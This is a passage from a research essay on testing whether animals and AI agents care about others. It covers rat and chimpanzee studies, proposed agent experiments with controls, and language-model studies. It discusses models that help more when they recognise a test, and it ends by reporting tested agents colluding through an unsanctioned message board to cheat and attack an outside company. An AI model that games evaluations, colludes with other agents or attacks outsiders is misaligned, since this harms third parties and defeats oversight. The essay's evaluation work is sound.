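|---|---|---|
| Victim dissimilar (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Victim similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

An easy exit reduced help only in the first row. If the students had helped only to end their own discomfort, it should have reduced help in both rows.

Groups of 11 are small. A student who walks out also still remembers what is happening in the room, so some may have helped because they expected to feel guilty later. With a trained agent, a tester can at least check for such a memory by offering the agent an easy way to leave and probing its hidden state afterward for any trace of the partner's need.

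### The trapped rat

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a free rat in an arena with a plastic tube that held its cagemate. The free rat could open the tube by tipping over a door. After 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats were opening it regularly, compared with only 5 of 40 in the control groups. Some control rats had an empty tube, some had a tube with a toy rat inside, and some had an empty tube with their cagemate loose behind a screen.

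The free rat may have opened the door because it wanted company. To test this, the researchers changed the tube so that the trapped rat came out into a separate arena. Nine rats that had already learned to open the door kept opening it for a cagemate over about four weeks, and eventually stopped opening it when the tube was empty. But *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* points out that these rats had all learned in the original version, where opening the door brought company. It describes a later experiment with inexperienced rats, which took longer to open the door when the trapped rat came out somewhere else. Rats in that experiment also kept trying the door when it never opened, so their behaviour may have been a by-product of staying close to the other rat.

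Specialists still disagree about why rats free other rats. *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats* describes the release effect as reliable across laboratories but its mechanism as debated. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* considers social contact an unlikely explanation, because rats free others even when contact is impossible. But Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues found that rats that released a soaked companion from a pool were drawn partly by the company and partly by the water.

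The trapped rats in the 2011 experiment may also have needed help less than they seemed to. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, gave hamsters access to a tube and sometimes locked them in it, and the hamsters kept entering it. This result may not apply to rats, and the rats in the 2011 experiment did make more alarm calls when one of them was trapped. Still, a tester should confirm that the recipient is worse off without help before counting anything as help.

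### What the rats gave up

In another version, the arena held two tubes, one with the cagemate and one with five chocolate chips. The free rats opened both about equally quickly, and Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason concluded that freeing a cagemate was worth about as much to them as chocolate. The free rats ate 3.5 chips on average when the other tube held a cagemate and 4.8 when it was empty, so freeing the cagemate came with a loss of about 1.3 chips.

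However, equal speed doesn't show equal value when little effort is required. A person might pick up a coin and a banknote equally quickly. *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation to Liberate a Trapped Cage-Mate* describes a better method, in which rats had to do more and more work to open the door until they gave up. They worked harder for sugar than for a trapped companion.

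### Whose distress does the helper want to end?

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason concede that a rat may open the door to end distress that is "either their own or that of the trapped rat". In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016), Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues gave free rats midazolam, which reduces anxiety. Rats on the high dose opened the door for a cagemate on an average of 1.0 of the 12 days, compared with 4.0 for rats injected with salt water and 5.7 for rats given no injection. Rats on the same dose opened a tube of chocolate on 5.0 days, so they were still able to open doors.

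So the free rat's own emotional state seems to matter, but this fits two accounts. The rat may want to calm itself, or its distress may be how the other's trouble moves it to help, as Nichols allows. In the same study, the rats whose stress hormone rose most when they saw a trapped cagemate were slowest to free one later, which is harder to explain if rats help only to calm themselves. The researchers did not give the rats an easy way to escape the sight, which would have been the most useful comparison.

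### A free choice for chimpanzees

Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005), in *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, tested help that required no sacrifice. A chimpanzee chose between two options that gave it the same food, one of which also gave food to a chimpanzee in the enclosure opposite or next door. Any positive welfare weight should therefore have made the chooser favor the generous option.

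Choosing the generous option half the time or more would prove little, because an animal might prefer one side of the apparatus or like the sight of more food. The researchers therefore repeated the choice with nobody in the other enclosure. Seven chimpanzees in Louisiana chose the generous option 56% of the time when alone and 58% with a partner present. Eleven in Texas chose it 48% of the time in both conditions. The option's position mattered much more than a partner's presence. In Louisiana, the odds of choosing the generous option were nearly twice as high when it was on the right.

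In extra trials where one option fed only the actor and the other fed only the partner's side, the Texas chimpanzees fed themselves more than 90% of the time, so they were paying attention to their own food. This doesn't show that they were paying attention to their partner's food. A null result is also informative only if the test would have detected concern, and Silk and colleagues had no group of chimpanzees known to care about their partners on which to check that.

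Other designs have produced different results. *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* reports a positive result. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* notes that animals generally appear more helpful in tests where a partner needs assistance than in tests where they choose between payoffs. Some positive results are misleading. In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, the animals slightly favoured the generous option in two comparisons but showed no such preference in a third, and the researchers concluded that the larger quantity of food had attracted them.

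### A proposed test

This proposed test combines existing methods. Agents A and B have separate rooms, and each displays its energy level as a row of lights. If A pulls a lever in its room, B gets a meal through a pipe. The pull lowers A's discounted return by a cost c and raises B's by a benefit b, both measured in the same unit.

During training, A earns reward only for its own energy. Episodes run to a fixed length even if an agent dies, and nobody can impose fines. A and B have separate networks, and the designers don't select trained networks by how well the group did. A needs some reason to learn what B's lights mean, or it will fail the second check. It could share a foraging ground with neighbours that move early when hungry and late when fed. An early move should leave A a better patch half the time and a worse one the other half. Knowing whether B is hungry then helps A, but B's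 hunger is neither good nor bad for A on average.

*Competence.* A refusal is informative only if A knows how to help. A can learn this alone. By being in the room that a lever's pipe leads to, it can learn that the lever feeds that room. It can also learn that the number of bars on a lever shows how much it loses by pulling it. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening response*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained rats to open the door, then measured how quickly they opened an empty tube and one with food in it, and only then put a cagemate inside. The rats opened the door more often and sooner when the tube held a cagemate than when it was empty.

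*Measurement.* The tester freezes A's network, so that the test doesn't train away the disposition it is meant to measure. A recurrent network can still adapt through its hidden state, so the tester should clear that state between trials and give most weight to A's first encounter with each situation. The tester then varies c from zero upward for several values of b, and records the cost c* at which A stops helping more often than not. If repayment is out of the question, A should stop where c equals w × b, so

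w = c* / b

If A stops helping at 0.1 when b is 0.5, at 0.2 when b is 1 and at 0.4 when b is 2, then w is 0.2 in all three cases. If A stops at 0.2 every time, its willingness to help doesn't depend on how much good the help does, and dividing by b would give three different, meaningless weights.

It would also be useful to train two sets of agents, one that never has a chance to help during training and one that can sometimes help without losing reward. If only the first set helps when tested, the tendency to help probably disappears with experience.

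### Subtracting repayment

Suppose A has learned that a partner it feeds will return the favour five steps later with probability 0.6, that the favour is worth one unit to A, and that A's discount factor is 0.95. The expected repayment is

0.6 × 0.95⁵ × 1 ≈ 0.46

Helping therefore benefits A at any cost below about 0.46, even if A cares nothing for its partner. An agent that helps at a cost of 0.3 gains a net 0.16, so we can't infer from its help whether it cares about its partner. Someone who ignored reciprocation and set b to 1 would infer a welfare weight of at least 0.3.

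When repayment is possible, the stopping point becomes

c* = w × b + expected repayment

This leaves out the small weight A might give to what B loses by repaying. Suppose c* is 0.61, 0.76 and 1.06 when b is 0.5, 1 and 2. Each extra unit of benefit then raises c* by 0.30. That slope is w, and the remaining 0.46 is repayment. The method depends on B returning a fixed amount. If B returned more when it had received more, part of the slope would also be repayment.

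The probability in the formula is A's own estimate, which may differ from the true one. A cautious tester can assume that A is certain of being repaid, which raises the expected repayment to 0.77. Repayment would then not explain help at a cost of 0.8, unless A expects one favour to start a series of exchanges. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees and seven-year-old children made more generous choices after others had been generous to them. So a tester should also vary who has the first chance to help.

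Removing repayment is safer than subtracting it, provided A can tell that it is gone. The tester could give some partners a badge and let A learn, in an unrelated lending game, that those partners never repay. Loans in that game don't benefit the borrower, so A's only reason to lend is to be repaid. If A lends only to partners without the badge, it has learned what the badge means.

### The order of recipients

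*Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) reports that rats freed strangers of their own strain as they did cagemates, but not strangers of another strain. Rats that had shared a cage with one member of the other strain did free strangers of that strain. Rats fostered from birth by another strain also helped strangers of the foster strain. Familiarity with a strain seemed to matter, and contact with a single member could be enough to produce it. If the experiments had tested only cagemates and strangers of the rats' own strain, the rats' help would have seemed to extend much further than it did.

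The table orders recipients by how much their treatment can reveal. From the third row on, the recipient cannot repay.

| Recipient | What A's behaviour toward it can show |
|---|---|
| Training partner | Whether A helps at all |
| New partner of the same kind | Whether the help is tied to one individual |
| New partner that cannot repay | Whether A helps without a return |
| Being with a different body or different needs | Whether A responds to what the other needs, or only to a likeness of itself |
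| Member of a rival group | Whether past competition cancels the help |
| Object that only looks needy | Whether A responds to the need or to its outward sign |

The tester should present these in random order, so that A doesn't simply tire of helping by the end of the list.

When the recipient's needs differ from A's, the test should give A two levers, one for food and one for water. If the recipient needs water and food makes it ill, A must have had a chance to learn this, for instance by watching it drink and recover. Pulling the food lever then suggests that A is projecting its own needs, like the robot that shuts the dog in the charging cupboard. If A has shown that it knows which lever helps and pulls neither, even though it would lose nothing by helping, that is better evidence that A gives this recipient no weight in its choices.

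A may refuse to help a rival because it expects the rival, once well fed, to use its strength against A, so refusal alone doesn't show that A doesn't care about the rival. To rule out this motive, experimenters should make the encounter their last, prevent the rival from reaching A or A's group afterwards, and train A beforehand to recognize a sign that both conditions hold.

The object could be a box with the same row of lights but no energy level behind them. Helping the box is evidence against concern only if A knows that the lights don't show an energy level. If A has had no chance to learn this, its help reflects a mistake about the box, not a lack of concern. Before the test, A should therefore see the lights go on and off at random, whatever anyone does for the box.

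### Controls

Four controls belong in every version of the test.

- *No need present.* B is in its room with full energy, and in other trials the room is empty. Concern predicts that A leaves the lever alone. The rate at which it pulls anyway is the baseline to subtract, as with the chimpanzees that chose while alone.
- *Scrambled need signal.* B's lights show its energy from some other, randomly chosen moment. If the lights guide A, it should now feed B at the wrong times. If A still feeds B when B is truly hungry, some other cue is giving the hunger away. If A's pulls had nothing to do with the lights before the scrambling either, it is following a routine. Sanyal's false-signal lesion works on the same principle.
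- *Escape available.* For a cost of 0.02, A can go through a door and no longer see B or its lights. An agent that wants only to end its own distress should leave whenever helping costs more than that. The tester has to teach A about the door beforehand.
- *No episode ending at the partner's death.* The episode continues for its full length, with A's own rewards unchanged, and A must have experienced this in training. Otherwise A may keep B alive to protect its own future income.

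The test should also be run on agents whose level of concern for their partner is already known. Silk and colleagues could not make this check, but designers of learning agents can, because they can build a welfare weight into the reward, as Yoshida and Man did. A laboratory could train agents with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 on the partner's return and put them through the whole procedure. If the test measures a weight of 0.05 in agents trained with 0.5, it is missing concern, and a zero from an ordinary agent is weak evidence that the agent lacks concern. If it measures 0.2 in agents trained with 0, something other than concern is producing help.

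### Finding unfamiliar partners

A laboratory that trains all its agents together will have trouble finding unfamiliar agents to test them with. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, can supply them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios in which the agents under test meet others that were not in their training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) sets out the protocol. The agents under test, called the *focal population*, already know the physical environment, or *substrate*, so any change in their behaviour should come from the unfamiliar agents rather than the environment.

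To use this to test for concern, a tester would add the lever, the lights and a loss of reward for helping to a substrate, train the focal agents there, and bring in partners from separate training runs. The partners should also behave differently from one another, since agents trained separately on the same game may still act alike.

Melting Pot's score measures what the focal agents earn, so an agent that exploits every stranger it meets could score very well. To test for costly help, the tester has to record how much more each stranger gains when the focal agent is free to act than when the focal agent's lever is disconnected, and how much the focal agent gives up to produce the difference. The suite's designers say that its problems seem to call for an understanding of trust, generosity and forgiveness, but an agent can understand all three and use that understanding only to raise its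 own score.

### Why training runs are the unit of replication

Suppose a laboratory trains five agents by the same method, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights and early experiences. Each agent then gets 1,000 chances to help by giving up a fixed amount of reward. One agent helps 90% of the time, another 10%, and the other three never, for an average of 20%.

If the laboratory treats this as 5,000 independent observations, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, and the method appears to reliably produce agents that help a fifth of the time, though none of the five agents helps at that rate. But each agent's 1,000 episodes come from a single network, so they show what that network does and almost nothing about what the next run will produce. Calculated from the five runs, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, roughly thirty times larger, and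 the 95% interval runs from zero to nearly 70%. More episodes from the same agents would barely narrow that interval.

Animal researchers face the same choice, and they count animals rather than sessions. The 30 rats with trapped cagemates had 360 sessions in total, but the main result was reported as 23 rats out of 30. In the midazolam study, every group of 16 contained at least six rats that never opened the door consistently, so the group average described few individuals well.

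A small number of runs is especially misleading when the result is negative. If none of three runs produces helpers, the method could still produce them in up to 63% of runs, at 95% confidence. If none of 20 runs does, that limit falls to 14%. Training takes a lot of compute, and studies often use few runs. *RPM* (2022), a study of how well agents generalise in Melting Pot, used three seeds for its own method and four for the methods it compared, with 200 million frames of experience per run. Three or four runs may be enough to compare average scores, but they can't show that a disposition is absent.

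Testing a single trained agent over many episodes can show whether that agent will help. But many training runs are needed to show that a certain kind of training produces concern, or to predict what a retrained version of the agent will do.

### Reading the results

The table gives invented results for five agents, each with a different motive. Each entry is c*, the highest cost at which the agent still helps, when b is 1. Repayment is worth 0.46 in the first two rows and is impossible in the rest. The last three rows use the training partner.

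| Recipient or control | Repayment only | Routine | Own distress | Narrow concern | Inclusive concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner | 0.46 | Over 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| New partner | 0.46 | Over 1 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| New partner, cannot repay | 0 | Over 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Different body and needs | 0 | Over 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rival | 0 | Over 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
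| Needy-looking object | 0 | Over 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner cannot repay | 0 | Over 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Partner cannot repay, no need | 0 | Over 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner cannot repay, exit costs 0.02 | 0 | Over 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With the training partner, every agent helps at 0.3, including the one that is only trading. The agent with inclusive concern gives up less for its training partner than the agents with narrow concern or distress of their own.

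An agent that stops helping when repayment stops has not shown enough concern to make even the smallest sacrifice in the test. This could be a *false negative*, a failure to detect existing concern. The agent may not have seen the lights or connected the lever with B's room, or its concern may have a weight of 0.01, too small to detect in a test that went up in steps of 0.05. The competence trials, a probe for B's hunger and the agents with built-in weights can distinguish these explanations.

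The routine is the worst false positive. It helps everyone, however much it loses by doing so, and a tester who had run only the first five rows would rank it as the most caring agent. But it also feeds a box and a partner that is already full. In the earlier table of rival explanations, habit was the motive that didn't depend on how much the agent lost by helping, so the lack of an upper limit on that loss is itself a warning sign.

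Until the exit opens, an agent that helps to relieve its own distress behaves exactly like one with narrow concern, except that its concern appears to extend further when it meets strangers. The exit test can be wrong in both directions. An agent that cares about B but has a poor memory may forget B once the lights are out of sight, and so appear not to care. An agent with a good memory may still be distressed after leaving and help to relieve that distress, and so appear to care. Probing the hidden state after the agent leaves shows which has happened. If the distress persists and the agent goes back to help, Nichols would probably call that concern.

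An agent that helps only familiar kinds of beings still cares about them, because it gives them a weight of 0.30 that repayment, routine and escape don't explain. Before concluding that it gives strangers no weight, the tester should check that it can recognise a stranger's need. The rat experiments suggest a follow-up in which the agent spends time alongside one being of the unfamiliar kind, with no reward for helping it, and then meets a different one. If the agent now helps, either acquaintance has widened its concern or it has only now learned to recognise when that kind of being needs help.

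For inclusive concern, the weight is small, and the evidence is the pattern across rows. The weight is positive for the stranger, the rival and the being with different needs, and disappears for the box and the full partner. A rule such as "feed whoever is hungry" could produce the same column, so the tester also needs a case like the poisonous second apple. The tester should also publish the result of every run, because a mean weight of 0.10 over 20 runs could come from 20 agents that each care a little, or from two with a weight of 1 and eighteen with none.

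## Running the checks on language-model agents

The agents described so far began with random weights and learned from rewards in small worlds. To build a language-model agent, developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The network therefore learns from many descriptions of people comforting friends, sharing food and explaining why one should, before it receives any reward. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, and finally connect it to tools or a game. If the agent then helps B, it may only be continuing the text as a kind person would, or doing what its developers rewarded.

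### The first check rarely comes out clean

One common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. This reward is social because it depends on another's state, in this case a person's approval. But a person's approval can differ from their welfare. Someone who asks about a growing mole may prefer "probably nothing" to "see a doctor this week", and the reward would then favour the answer that leaves them worse off.

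In *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, Hewson (2024) argues that such training produces kind behaviour without an inner motive for kindness, and that a model seeking influence could learn to look altruistic. This is a position paper without experiments. If Hewson means that outside rewards can never create concern, the claim is too strong, because concern can have a selfish origin. Hewson proposes an agent that maximises the rewards of everyone it knows of and estimates those rewards by assuming they resemble its own. The same assumption led the robot to shut the dog in the charging cupboard.

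A tester can't remove the human text from a language model's training, but can add to it and see what changes. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, on sets of invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. The sets had matching tasks and settings and differed only in the users' main motive. Users mostly wanted to help others in one set, exploit others in another, pursue legitimate goals of their own in a third, and simply get a task done in the fourth.

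This training didn't reward treating anyone well or badly, yet the copies that had read about exploitative users trusted people less and sent them less money in simulated games. In another simulation, five agents shared a resource that they could use up. When a copy that had read about exploitative users joined four agents that otherwise sustained the resource, none of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months. When the copy had read about helpful users instead, 14 of 15 did. Each set of documents was used in only three training runs, so the 15 groups that failed included at most three separately trained copies. Most of the main results did recur with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B.

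So a clean reward isn't enough for a language model to pass the first check. The auditor also has to examine the model's training text, where a small share of documents may matter. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when documents about exploitation made up only 1% of the training text.

### Asking the model whether it cares

Language models readily describe themselves as kind, but they may have learned to do so because people often write such descriptions and raters tend to like them. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared what 24 models claimed with what they chose. Each model rated itself from 1 to 7 on 15 statements about altruism. It also faced 17 choices between a selfish and a generous option, three times each. The average self-rating was 5.65, which Andric converts to 77.5% of the scale, while the models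 chose the generous option 65.6% of the time.

The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them need not be overconfidence, as Andric calls it. A self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 isn't a prediction of generosity in 77.5% of cases. The self-ratings were also a poor guide to which models chose generously, which is a more useful result. The correlation was 0.36, and with only 24 models the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.66.

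The choices given to the models also cause problems. Andric told the models that they were advising a friend, so a model that recommended donating $100 gave up nothing itself. In a pilot study with a third, balanced option, every model chose that option every time, so a tester who ran only that version would have found no differences between the models.

Human-like patterns in a model's answers don't show whether it cares about others, either. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) found that models say they are more willing to help when social expectations are strong and less willing when helping requires more sacrifice. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that write out their reasoning give away more money after researchers induce sadness in them, as people do. A model that cares might behave in these ways, but so would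 a model that is good at predicting what people would say.

### Training language models in theory of mind

The second check looks easier, because a tester can ask a language model what B believes. Several groups have used reinforcement learning to improve the answers. The model answers the same question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training favours attempts that score above the average for that question. One such scheme rewards only correctness and format, not anyone's welfare. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 2, and the right format adds half a point. If two of eight attempts are correct and all have the right format, two score 2.5, six score −1.5 and the average is −0.5. Training then makes the correct answers, which score 3 points above average, more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

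In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different combinations of three collections of stories and dialogues. Scores on the collections used for training rose sharply, in one case from 27% to 91.5%. On a fourth collection, OpenToM, which was not used in training, the seven resulting models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. Before this training, the model scored 59.2% on OpenToM when asked to reason step by step.

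In one especially odd result, a model trained on a collection called HiToM did better on the hardest questions than on the easiest. It scored 73.3% on questions about what one character believes, and 94.2% on questions about what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth believes.

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. A model can answer 99% of the hardest questions in HiToM by always naming the place where the object was when the first character mentioned in the chain left the room, without reasoning about the other characters. Zhong and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in eight popular collections and found them in four, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. When Zhong and colleagues trained models on one of those four, the models scored lower on HiToM than the untrained models did.

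They then trained a model of the same size on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcuts, and the gains carried over:

- On a different collection without known shortcuts, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 70.4%. Ordinary training on correct answers lowered it to 56.8%.
- After training only on questions about what one character believes, accuracy on questions about what one character thinks another believes was 74.3%, compared with 45.7% before training.
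- When the researchers changed a word or two in a story so that the right answer flipped, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. After ordinary training it fell from 83.1% to 66.0%.

Sarangi and Salam's negative result is therefore stronger evidence about their training data than about reinforcement learning. The improvement on the new collection was still only about three points, so it is too early to say that the model had learned a general theory of mind.

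A model can also infer a belief correctly but fail to use it. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Noor, who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy, and the model has to predict what she will do. The researchers trained models to write an if-then rule before answering, such as "if Noor believes the pitcher contains the oat milk, she will use it". These models averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for models that reasoned freely. However, two of the four collections they used are among those with shortcuts. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward checked only whether the rule had the right form, not whether it was true or whether the answer depended on it.

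Researchers don't agree on what such tests measure. *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), describes a "ravine" between scientific and engineering views of what theory of mind is. Passing such a test also isn't enough to show concern, because an agent can know where Noor thinks the milk is without paying attention to what Noor needs. Changing one word in a long task description would work here too. A tester could replace "B has eaten" with "B has not eaten" and see whether the agent's help changes. Both Zhong and colleagues and Oh and colleagues warn that better social reasoning could also help a model manipulate people.

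### Giving away imaginary money

Many experiments on language models use the *dictator game*, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. Suppose a model gives away $30 of $100. If every dollar is worth the same to both players, no welfare weight explains this, because an agent with w below 1 should keep everything and one with w above 1 should give everything. If instead each extra dollar matters less the more a player has, a middle amount makes sense. With a logarithmic value for money, the best gift is

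100 × w / (1 + w)

so $30 implies a w of about 0.43, and an even split implies a w of 1. An even split could equally come from the rule "share equally". The measured weight therefore depends on an assumption about money that the game doesn't test.

The larger difficulty is that the model loses nothing by giving money away. When A stepped on the plate in its corridor, it gave up the kind of reward it had been trained on. A model that writes "30" has no less money than one that writes "0", and its answer usually affects no training reward. The answer may describe what a decent person would do. The answer also depends heavily on the instructions. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that differ only in whether they call the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker, to study what happens inside the network. *Benevolent Dictators?*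 (2025) varies the standing instructions, the wording and the amount at stake so that its estimates don't rest on a single prompt.

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for mainly measuring cooperation, and looks instead for willingness to accept a personal loss for the common good. To make that loss more than a number in a story, a tester could have the agent risk something its training rewarded, such as finishing its own task. Suppose an agent has a fixed number of steps for a programming job, and stopping to help another agent lowers its chance of finishing from 80% to 70% while raising the other's from 20% to 60%. If the two jobs matter equally, helping implies a welfare weight of at least 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The tester would still have to check that training hadn't rewarded the agent for helping anyone who asks.

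Some forms of reinforcement learning may weaken generosity that a model learned from text. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in public goods games, where players keep points or put them into a shared pot. Models built for step-by-step reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often kept their points, while other models mostly cooperated. Perhaps training on problems with checkable answers makes a model treat the game as a problem to solve. But the models also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that this training was the cause.

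### Changing who receives the help

Kumar and colleagues also varied the recipient. In their trust game, the model started with $10 and chose how much to send to another player, who received triple that amount and could return some of it. In some versions a random device decided how much came back, but the other player still kept the rest. The table gives the average amount sent after the model had seen a record of ten past exchanges.

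| Record | Who decides the return | Model trained on helpful users | Model trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | A person | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Generous | A user of AI assistants | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Generous | A random device | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Exploitative | A person | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Exploitative | A random device | $5.40 | $7.20 |

In the bottom two rows, another player stands to gain from the transfer, and the record suggests that little will come back. The models trained on exploitative users sent almost nothing when a person made the decision and most of their money when a device did. An unconditional weight on the other player's welfare doesn't explain this difference, because it should have led them to send similar amounts in both cases. They may have been refusing to reward a person who exploits others, or they may have expected a random device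 to return more next time.

The second row shows a bias against a group persisting despite favorable evidence about an individual. A record of generosity earned AI users about half as much as it earned other people. However, these games mix trust with giving. When repayment was impossible, models trained on helpful users gave AI users more on average, but the results for models trained on exploitative users varied widely between training runs.

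In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) removed the chooser's own payoff from the decision. They assigned 64 language-model agents to two groups with no meaningful difference between them. An agent then chose among 13 ways of dividing points between two others, where more for one always meant less for the other. When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured members of their own group. When the researchers said that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared.

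Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm about treating people fairly, which applies only while the agent believes it is dealing with people. They found that favouritism could return when the agent was unsure whether it was. An agent that cared only about people would behave the same way, so the result doesn't show whether the agent is following a rule or acting from concern. Making one recipient needier would help distinguish the two, because an agent following a rule of equal treatment would split resources evenly between a starving person and an agent that needs nothing, while an agent concerned for the person would not. Testers could also add an animal whose needs differ from both.

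In Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, the recipient was supposedly the model itself. Two models played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 10 points each per round. If C is a player's contribution and T the total, the player receives

(10 − C) + 1.6 × T / 2

Each point contributed therefore lowers the giver's payoff by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 0.8. In a single round, contributing is worthwhile only for an agent with a welfare weight above 0.25. Over 20 rounds, an agent might also contribute in the hope that the other player will contribute in return.

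The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. The second description was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 was playing Qwen3. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when told it was playing itself. In the second version of the experiment, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasoning.

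| Model | Told to serve the group: first version | Second version | Told to be selfish: first version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | 2.98 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | 3.25 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | 0.35 | 1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | 2.64 | −0.63 |

An agent that simply cared more about copies of itself would have given more under both sets of instructions. These models gave less when told to serve the group and more when told to be selfish, and most of the effect vanished in the second version. The researchers changed three things at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. Other work finds some favouritism toward AI systems, though it measures agreement rather than willingness to make a sacrifice. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a majority's answer 13.3% of the time when they knew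 nothing about its members, and 17.4% when the majority were AI systems and the contrasting group was human.

### Unfamiliar partners

The 2024 Concordia Contest applied Melting Pot's method to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code that managed its memory and instructions. The agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, chose a pub with friends, negotiated an alliance between villages and played games on a reality show.

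The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final ones had new settings and partners. The submitted agent joined a majority of unfamiliar agents in some final scenarios, while copies of it formed the majority in others. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Agents did worse where they had to persuade others or discourage antisocial behaviour. Some participants reported much higher scores in practice than in the final, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios.

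These scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, but the design remains useful. As a test of concern for others, it is limited because it rewards agents for finding mutual gains, which even an agent that cares about no one has good reason to seek. The organisers' background players included naive altruists, and some scenarios gave agents chances to exploit others. Recording how the submitted agents treated those altruists would make part of the contest an exploitable-partner test.

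### When the agent recognises the test

Language models' training data presumably includes books and papers about the dictator game, so a model may be able to infer what the experimenter is looking for. This can distort the result in either direction. A model that recognises a test of kindness may give the approved answer, while one that recognises an exercise in game theory may give the selfish solution from the textbook. A model may also detect that the other player doesn't exist, in which case keeping the money harms nobody.

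Long and Teplica found signs of this in their models' written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes wrote that "the human" had restated the rules and might want it to reconsider its strategy. Such remarks appeared in only 35 of 18,000 rounds, all when the model had been told it was playing itself. But a model may respond to cues like the restated rules without mentioning them.

Even if an agent recognises only some trials as tests, the results can hide how it would behave outside testing. Suppose it recognises 60% of the trials as tests and always helps in those, but helps only 10% of the time otherwise. It will help in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%, of trials. Running more trials would make that figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

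Hiding the choice to help inside an ordinary task should make the test harder for the agent to recognize. For example, an agent whose instructions don't mention generosity might be repairing a program when it finds that another agent's job is about to fail. A tester can also train a probe to detect whether the network represents the situation as a test, then compare how often the agent helps when that signal is strong and when it is weak. If the agent helps less often when the signal is weak, its rate of helping in obvious tests is a poor guide to what it will do in ordinary work.

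### Cooperation that harmed an outsider

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. The research organisation METR reported this in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents gave up their own attempts at the task to gather information for the others.

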